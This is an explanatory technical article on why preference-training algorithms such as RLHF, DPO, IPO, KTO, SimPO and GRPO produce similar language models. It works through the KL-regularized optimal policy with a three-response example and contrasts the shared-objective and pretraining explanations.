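# Why different preference-training algorithms give similar models: the shared-objective explanation and the pretraining explanation

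## Preference training and the two explanations of similar results

Preference training adjusts a language model so that it gives more of the answers people prefer. Developers apply it once the model can already write fluent text. The training data consists of comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Several algorithms can train a model on these comparisons. The best known are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method from 2023. Copies of one model trained with different algorithms often end up very similar. There are two common explanations for this, and they have quite different implications for where a model's good behaviour comes from.

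### From pretraining to preference pairs

In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in each document. The result is a base model, a language model that has not yet had instruction or preference training. Predicting well requires a lot of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication requires the algorithm for multiplying, and continuing a forum argument requires some model of the people arguing.

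A base model continues documents, though, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which is built on the same base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

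Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of the change from the first kind of output to the second. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, using the same next-word objective as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, whose recipe most later work follows. They used roughly 13,000 training prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus.

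A demonstration shows the model one good answer, while a preference pair shows it which of two answers is better. Lambert illustrates a difference in style with two responses to a user who has a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One tells the user they'll be fine and should run through the slides a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking it. The other says the stress is normal, suggests a single practice run, has the user pick the one or two points the audience should remember, and then tells them they can rest. If a labeler marks the second as better, the prompt and the two responses become a preference pair, with a chosen response and a rejected one. Neither response contains an error, and it would be hard to write a rule that separates them, so developers ask for comparisons instead. The labels are noisy, though, and the labelers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one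 another only about 73% of the time.

### Reward, policy and the KL penalty

The theory borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good that response is. Nobody observes rewards directly, since labelers only make choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

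$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is three points higher has about a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predictions. Fitting a reward to preference data means finding the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. All of this depends on the substantial assumption that people choose in the way the formula describes.

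A reward fitted to some tens of thousands of comparisons is only trustworthy for responses that resemble the ones labelers saw. If a policy does nothing except chase the reward, it tends to find strange responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of a model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the trained policy for moving away from it. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

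$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The divergence averages it over the responses the policy gives, so it measures how much more probable those responses are under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the reference answers the panicking user bluntly half the time and warmly half the time. A policy that is warm 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37, and one that is always warm has a divergence of 0.69. If the reference gives a response only once in a million tries, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of 13.8. So the divergence rises much more when a policy takes up something the reference almost never does than when it drops something the reference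 does often.

The *KL penalty* is this divergence times a coefficient $\beta$ that the developer picks. The policy then has to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. With a large $\beta$ the policy stays near the reference, and with a small one it has more room to pursue reward.

### What RLHF and DPO do

RLHF, as used here, has two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In the second stage, the policy, which starts as the fine-tuned model, writes responses to new prompts and the reward model scores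 them. Developers subtract the KL penalty from the score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is *online* training, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just produced, so the training data change as the model does.

DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. It goes straight to the preference pairs. For each pair it divides the probability of the chosen response under the policy by its probability under the reference, which gives a ratio $\rho_{\text{chosen}}$. It does the same for the rejected response to get $\rho_{\text{rejected}}$, and pushes the first ratio up relative to the second by minimizing

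$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_{\text{chosen}} - \beta \log \rho_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. The update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Standard DPO is *offline* training because the responses come from a fixed set collected beforehand. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert describes DPO as collapsing the two stages of RLHF into one and counts it among the "interchangeable optimizers".

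### The reference policy is usually not the pretrained model

Both methods hold the policy near a reference, which is usually a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model rather than the pretrained base model. Rafailov and colleagues define the reference as the initial SFT model, and where no such model existed, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise say the reference is usually the SFT policy that training starts from. Their scores below, for models with 13 billion parameters, show how far that policy can be from the base model. The preference data in the last two rows come from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written responses and labels.

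| Model | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| After SFT (Tülu 2) | 91.8 | 56.6 |
| After SFT, then DPO | 91.9 | 69.3 |
| After SFT, then PPO | 91.8 | 71.5 |

The safety score rose by 59 points before any preference training. DPO and PPO then produced nearly identical scores because both left the reference model's score almost unchanged. The pretraining explanation could still hold if SFT only brought out what the base model could already do, which the table doesn't test. But the table does rule out the simpler idea that a KL penalty ties a model to its pretrained behaviour.

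The word "base" is similarly confusing in the literature. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares a wide range of algorithms and reports their gains over a "base model", but that model is Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which had already been instruction-trained. We can learn little about a raw pretrained model from agreement among algorithms that start from an instruction-trained one.

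### Two explanations of the agreement

When researchers train copies of one model on the same preferences with different algorithms, the copies often get similar scores. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outscored DPO by an average of only 0.7 points across five preference datasets. Li found no variant of DPO that beat the original by a statistically significant margin, but the gaps between families of methods were much wider on the mathematics task that Li trained the models for.

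According to the shared-objective explanation, preference-training algorithms give similar models because they solve the same problem. RLHF and DPO both aim to maximize reward minus the KL penalty. For a given reward, reference policy and value of $\beta$, exactly one policy does that best, and it has a known formula, so two methods that both get close to it are close to each other. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this claim. If the optimization is exact and the policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards, then online and offline methods have the same optima, however few or narrow the preference data. The paper also reports that online methods do better in practice, so at least one of these idealizations must fail. Pretraining plays no part in this argument. If the reference model behaved badly and the labelers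 preferred insults, the algorithms should still produce similar models, all of them insulting.

According to the pretraining explanation, a base model can already write like the many patient, honest and helpful people in its corpus, because it has learned to predict their words well. On this view, preference training only has to make one of those characters the default, which is easy enough for any competent algorithm. Marks and colleagues write that post-training "elicits and refines" a persona the model learned in pretraining. There is some direct evidence that the assistant character is inherited in this way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction in the internal activity of two instruction-tuned models that corresponds to their assistant character, and pushed the matching base models along it. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of human being. *Synthetic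 Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual assistant as a blend of voices from the corpus, "lightly anchored by post-training", and treats this as a weakness to fix. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* (2026) makes the broadest claim. It groups RLHF, DPO and their relatives together as ways of selecting from a "normative prior", a sense of what people do and find reasonable that the model absorbed from human text.

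None of these works bases its argument on the similarity of different algorithms. Treating that similarity as evidence for the pretraining view is a natural further inference, since if the choice of method hardly matters, the method itself may contribute hardly anything. Lambert, who has long argued that post-training mostly extracts what a base model already has, now expects that view to hold only for lighter post-training recipes, because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing used for the strongest models. Both explanations can also be true, since a shared optimum could explain why the results are similar while pretraining explains much of the good behaviour.

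If the similar results of different algorithms showed that pretraining supplies alignment (behaviour in line with what users and developers intend), they would be a reason to expect aligned behaviour from almost any recipe. The Cosmos Institute does hold, on other grounds, that partial alignment should be the default expectation for models trained on human text. A developer who took the similar results as proof of this would have less reason to choose preference data carefully. But if the algorithms give similar results because they share an objective, the similarity is not evidence that most recipes are safe, and the outcome depends on the reference model and the reward. Ivison and colleagues, for example, trained the SFT model with the safety score of 91.8 on votes that volunteers cast in 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The score fell to 67.3 with DPO and to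 79.4 with PPO.

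## The policy that RLHF and DPO both aim for

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for RLHF on language models, gave the formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. Four years later, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to derive DPO.

The algebra is short, and a reader can check it by hand using a model with only three possible responses. For the user from earlier who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, response A sets out a plan for the evening, B offers brief reassurance, and C brushes the user off.

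| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (plan) | 0.2 | 2 |
| B (reassurance) | 0.5 | 1 |
| C (brush-off) | 0.3 | 0 |

### Finding the best policy

With the prompt fixed, we can leave $x$ out of the notation and put the reward and the KL penalty under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

When $\beta = 1$, keeping the reference policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.9 and no penalty, so $J = 0.9$. Always giving A raises the reward to 2, but the penalty is $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$, so $J$ is only 0.39. Maximizing the reward alone is therefore worse here than keeping the reference, and the best policy is between the two.

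To find it, take $-\beta$ outside the brackets and write $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$. The two logarithms then combine:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The only trouble is that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. In the example they are $0.2 \times 7.39 = 1.48$ for A, $0.5 \times 2.72 = 1.36$ for B and $0.3 \times 1 = 0.30$ for C, which add up to 3.14. Call this total $Z$, the normalizing constant. Dividing each term by $Z$ gives a proper distribution:

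$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now put $Z\pi^*(y)$ in place of the old denominator, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same calculation and describes it as a known result from research that treats control as probabilistic inference. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy can only affect the second. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (This is Gibbs' inequality, which follows from $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$.) The maximum is therefore only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

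In the example, dividing by 3.14 gives probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.10 for C. The average reward is 1.38 and the divergence from the reference is 0.23, so $J = 1.14$, which is $\log 3.14$ up to rounding. The identity also gives the shortfall in $J$ for any other policy. It is 0.24 for the unchanged reference and 0.75 for the policy that always gives A. Because $\beta = 1$, these shortfalls equal the two policies' divergences from $\pi^*$.

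B's probability fell from 0.50 to 0.43 even though its reward of 1 is above the reference's average of 0.9. A second proof, in Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), helps explain why. It uses a Lagrange multiplier to show that $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every response at the optimum. If it were higher for one response than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would raise $J$. The common value is $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.14 here. A response gains probability only if its reward is higher than that, so B loses probability.

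The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, so $\pi^*$ is the reference policy updated on the reward. On this view, the KL penalty helps define the target, because without it there would be no prior to update.

### How β sets the influence of the reference

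The reward enters the formula only as $r/\beta$. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.11 at $\beta = 10$, 2.72 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The same three responses therefore have very different optima at different values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
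| 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.000000003 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At $\beta = 10$, the policy is hard to distinguish from the reference and still brushes the user off more than a quarter of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always gives the plan. These policies are close to the two limits Zhao describes. As $\beta$ grows, the optimum approaches the reference, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the best-rewarded response among those the reference can produce. The last two columns of the table also show the best trade-offs available, because a policy with more reward at the same divergence would have a higher $J$ than the optimum, which is impossible.

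Values of $\beta$ near 0.1 are common in practice. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, while Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for Reddit posts. In the three-response example, a $\beta$ of 0.1 leaves the reference with almost no influence. The effect is less drastic for real text because the boost applies to a whole response. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of one, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a summary one standard deviation better than another gets a relative boost of about 22,000. For a 75-token summary (a token is a word or a piece of one), that averages about 14% per token.

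The reference model can still account for much of the result at such settings. In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked labelers to judge only the style, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. For instance, if we added a response D to the example with a reward of 10 and a reference probability of zero, its probability at the optimum would be $0 \cdot e^{10/\beta} / Z = 0$. The penalty also rules out D, because any policy that sometimes gives D has an infinite divergence from a reference that never does.

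Zhao points out that neural language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, though the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. When the probability is small but not zero, the formula allows training to make a very rare behaviour common if the reward is high enough relative to $\beta$. For example, if the reference gave D once in a million tries, the optimum would give it 0.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$.

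### From the best policy to the DPO loss

Up to this point the reward has come first and the policy has followed from it. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the probability of a response under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference, with the prompt $x$ back in the notation. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward then gives

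$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If we know the best policy, we can recover the reward that it is best for. The first term is easy to compute, because we can calculate the probability that a language model gives any response. The second term is infeasible to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of Ziegler and colleagues' model, there are more than $10^{350}$ sequences of 75 tokens.

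Fortunately, Bradley-Terry preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and subtracts out:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(x,y_1) - \beta \log \rho^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

In the example, at $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios of the optimal policy to the reference are 0.86 for A, −0.14 for B and −1.14 for C. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so each log-ratio is 1.14 below its reward. That 1.14 cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from another, so neighbouring responses still differ by exactly one point.

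Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy either, so nothing is lost when the constant drops out. With rewards of 7, 6 and 5, every term in the sum would be larger by a factor of $e^5$, and so would $Z$, so the probabilities would stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, of the rewards that differ only by such a constant, exactly one equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference. The proof assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. Under those assumptions, writing rewards as log-ratios doesn't restrict the preferences that the method can represent.

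The last step is to fit the policy to data. Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, so put the policy in training in its place and make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability above:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_{\text{chosen}} - \beta \log \rho_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

This is the DPO loss from the previous section, now derived from the RLHF objective. It looks like ordinary supervised learning, but DPO still learns a reward model, which Lambert warns people often miss. Unlike in RLHF, the reward model and the policy are the same network.

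### Getting the same numbers from the labels alone

DPO uses only labelers' choices between responses, not the rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 88%. Suppose there are enough labels for the data to match these frequencies exactly.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference. Every log-ratio is then zero, and the policy implies that each response beats each other response half the time. For a pair in which labelers prefer the first response with frequency $p$ and the policy implies a frequency $q$, the average loss is $-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q = p$. So the loss keeps falling until the policy implies 73% for A over B. At $\beta = 1$ this requires a difference of 1 between the log-ratios of A and B, because $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The odds of A against B must therefore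 be $e = 2.72$ times what they were under the reference, and the same goes for B against C:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{0.2}{0.5} \times 2.72 = 1.09, \qquad \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(C)} = \frac{0.5}{0.3} \times 2.72 = 4.53$$

The only three probabilities that have these ratios and add up to one are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty gave the same policy. This policy automatically fits the remaining pair, A and C, because their log-ratios differ by 2 and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88.

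RLHF gets there by a longer route. A reward model fitted to the same frequencies recovers the one-point gaps between the responses, and maximizing the KL-penalized reward then gives $\pi^*$. Either way, the ratio between two probabilities at the optimum depends only on the reference, the label frequency $p$ and $\beta$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

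*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that perfect DPO and perfect RLHF satisfy the same formula for the optimal policy if the model is expressive enough, the data contain the true preference frequencies, and these frequencies follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The agreement also holds at the other values of $\beta$, with the labels unchanged. At $\beta = 10$, DPO multiplies the log-ratios by 10 inside the logistic function, so a difference of 0.1 between the log-ratios of A and B accounts for the 73%. The policy barely moves, ending at 0.22, 0.50 and 0.27. At $\beta = 0.1$ the difference has to be 10, which makes A about 8,800 times as probable as B. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference in both methods, although in RLHF it scales the penalty for moving away and in DPO it is a multiplier inside the loss.

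So RLHF and DPO also need the same $\beta$ to have the same optimum. RLHF at $\beta = 1$ and DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ have quite different targets even with the same labels and reference. Comparisons between the two don't always fix $\beta$, and Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it continually during some of their training runs to hit a chosen divergence.

### Ideal optima and trained models

The derivation proves that the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is the same policy that minimizes the DPO loss, given Bradley-Terry preferences, exact label frequencies, and the same reference and $\beta$. Changing the reference or reversing the labels would change both optimal policies in the same way. The equality depends on these conditions, as the title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) indicates, and it covers only the optimum, not the path training takes to reach it.

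Away from the optimum, the two objectives can rank policies differently. At $\beta = 1$, consider a policy that gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.499 and C with 0.001. It beats the reference on the RLHF objective, where higher is better, by 1.05 to 0.90. On the DPO loss, where lower is better, it does worse than the reference, with 0.97 against 0.69 when the three pairs are weighted equally (the minimum is 0.51). RLHF averages over the policy's own responses, so making C very rare has little effect on its objective. The DPO loss includes every labeled pair, and 27% of labelers preferred C to B, while the policy implies that almost none would. An RLHF run and a DPO run that both stop short of the optimum can therefore end with different policies.

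Real training runs stop short of the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues could measure the gap in one experiment because they used a sentiment classifier as the reward and so knew the reward exactly. They estimated the optimum's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After PPO training on two million continuations, the length of their main runs, there was still "a significant gap from optimality", and more training closed most of it. They could check this only for policies fairly close to the reference, because policies further away would have required too many samples.

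Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar test on film reviews, again with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted each model's reward against its divergence from the reference. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward. No policy can achieve higher reward at a given divergence than the exact optimum, so the PPO runs that DPO beat can't have reached it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO-style methods optimize approximations of the objective rather than its exact form, which may partly explain the shortfall.

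## Which algorithms share the objective and which do not

Researchers have proposed dozens of preference-training algorithms since DPO, and some of them would produce a policy other than $\pi^*$ even with perfect data and optimization. We can sort the algorithms by applying each one to the same three responses as before (A, the plan; B, the reassurance; C, the brush-off), with the same Bradley-Terry labelers and a penalty coefficient of 1. An algorithm that shares the objective gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10.

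### RLHF, DPO and online DPO

PPO-based RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, as the derivation showed. So does any other reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the same reward minus the same KL penalty. One example is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which takes each sampled response's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other samples for that prompt. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

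Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs that the policy has just written and a labeler or reward model has just judged. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this doesn't change the optimum. One policy fits every pair, as in the worked example, so it doesn't matter how often each pair appears, provided the comparisons connect all the responses. If preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, there may be no policy that fits every pair, and the optimum then depends on the mix of pairs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a unique optimum for any given mix, but there is generally no formula for it.

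### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's parameters. A developer draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best one. With $n = 2$, the user gets A if at least one draw is A, which has probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The user gets C only if both draws are C, which has probability 0.09, and gets B with the remaining probability of 0.55.

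The best-of-n policy has a divergence of 0.16 from the reference and an average reward of 1.27. The best possible policy at that divergence gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.41, 0.46 and 0.12, and its average reward is 1.29. Best-of-n is therefore close to the shared optimum in average reward at the same divergence, although the two policies' probabilities differ by up to nine points.

Very rare responses are an exception, because best-of-n can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it was. Response D from the previous section has a reward of 10 and appears once in a million tries. Best-of-16 produces D at most 16 times in a million, while the shared optimum at $\beta = 1$ produces it 0.7% of the time.

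### IPO and KTO

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the reference policy and the KL penalty but changes the reward. A response earns its probability of winning a comparison against a fixed opponent policy $\mu$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting optimum, where $\tau$ is the penalty coefficient:

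$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\tau}$$

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes IPO as RLHF with an alternative reward. If the opponents come from the reference policy, A wins 73% of its comparisons, B 52% and C 31%. With these win rates and $\tau = 1$, IPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24, which is much closer to the reference than the shared optimum is.

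Some of that difference is only a matter of scale. With $\tau$ lowered to 0.21, IPO's optimum is 0.47, 0.44 and 0.09, almost the same as the shared one. But they match this closely only when the rewards are fairly close together. A probability of winning can't exceed 1, so a response that nearly everyone prefers scores only slightly higher than one that most people prefer. At the same $\tau$, IPO's optimum would produce response D fewer than ten times in a million.

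Azar and colleagues wanted this ceiling. If every labeler prefers A to B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the odds of A against B grow, and no value of $\beta$ stops them from growing without limit. IPO uses a squared loss instead:

$$\left(\log \rho_{\text{chosen}} - \log \rho_{\text{rejected}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

For a unanimous pair, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises if they move further apart. If a fraction $p$ of labelers prefer the first response, the best difference is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})/\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ that means 0.23 for A over B, 0.23 for B over C and 0.38 for A over C. No policy can have all three differences, because the A-over-C difference must equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.46. The policy that minimizes IPO's loss is therefore a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. DPO's best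 differences for these pairs are 1, 1 and 2, which a policy can have because 1 and 1 add up to 2.

In Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), labelers mark each response on its own as desirable or undesirable, so the method doesn't need pairs. *KTO* (2024) takes its loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. *SLIME* (2026) writes this loss in terms of $u = \beta(\log \rho - z_0)$, where $\rho$ is the same policy-to-reference ratio as in the DPO loss, and $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has diverged overall from the reference model. The loss is $\lambda_D(1 - \sigma(u))$ for a desirable response and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$ for an undesirable one. The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$.

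Suppose both weights are 1 and a fraction $p$ of labelers call a response desirable. The average loss is then $p - (2p - 1)\,\sigma(u)$. With $z_0$ held fixed, the loss keeps falling as $u$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half, whether $p$ is 55% or 95%. The majority determines whether $u$ rises or falls, but the labels don't set a finite value for $u$, as the 73% does in DPO. KTO therefore doesn't target the shared optimum, even though it uses a reference policy.

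### SimPO and ORPO

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the reward, and they require the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. They object that DPO raises a chosen response's probability relative to the reference model, while users see responses according to their actual probability. In their DPO-trained models, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. This result is compatible with the shared optimum, which at $\beta = 10$ still produces B more than twice as often as A.

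*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO's loss from a different objective, reward $r$ plus a bonus for entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability). The optimal policy for that objective is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ scales the bonus. In the example, with $\alpha = 1$, its probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The entropy formula is the shared formula with a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. Such a reference does little harm when there are three sensible responses to choose from, but it would be terrible for a real language model because most possible sequences of tokens are gibberish. The derivation also leaves out the margin and the division by length, which Çağatan and Akgün call practical additions, so even the entropy formula only roughly describes the full SimPO loss.

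Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also uses no reference model. It compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses in a logistic loss, and adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response. This lets developers do supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. It also means that ORPO's objective includes imitating the chosen responses, which is not part of maximizing reward minus a KL penalty.

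### GRPO with and without the KL term

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

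In its original form, GRPO also penalizes divergence from a reference policy, so one might expect it to share the RLHF optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that it doesn't. They looked for policies that a GRPO update leaves unchanged, ignoring the clipping that limits the size of each update. For large groups, such a policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \dfrac{r(y) - \bar{r}}{\beta s}}$$

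where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under $\pi$ itself. In the example, at $\beta = 1$, this works out at 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09.

GRPO's optimum differs from that of RLHF for two reasons. First, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $s$, which turns the penalty coefficient into $\beta s$, so the penalty weakens as the policy's rewards become more uniform. Second, its usual estimate of the KL penalty has the gradient of the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. If a developer corrects the estimate and stops dividing by $s$, GRPO has the same optimum as RLHF again.

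The difference can be large in practice. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun prove that the better answer gets a probability of at least $1/(1 + \beta^2)$ if the reference model ever gives that answer. At $\beta = 0.04$, the default in a popular training library at the time, this bound is 99.8%, however small the reward difference. The RLHF optimum would barely move from the reference if the reward difference were tiny.

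Without the KL term, any policy that gives only top-scoring responses is optimal. In the example, that means always giving A. When a checker only marks mathematics answers right or wrong, many policies are equally optimal, including one that gives correct answers in an unreadable style.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) nonetheless argue in the subtitle of *It Takes Two* that GRPO "is secretly DPO". Their proof covers right-or-wrong rewards and leaves out the KL term. They show that GRPO's gradient raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones, as DPO's does for chosen and rejected responses, so both fit a general definition of a contrastive loss. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) similarly proves that the gradients of DPO and of GRPO without clipping are built from the same differences between good and bad responses, with different positive weights.

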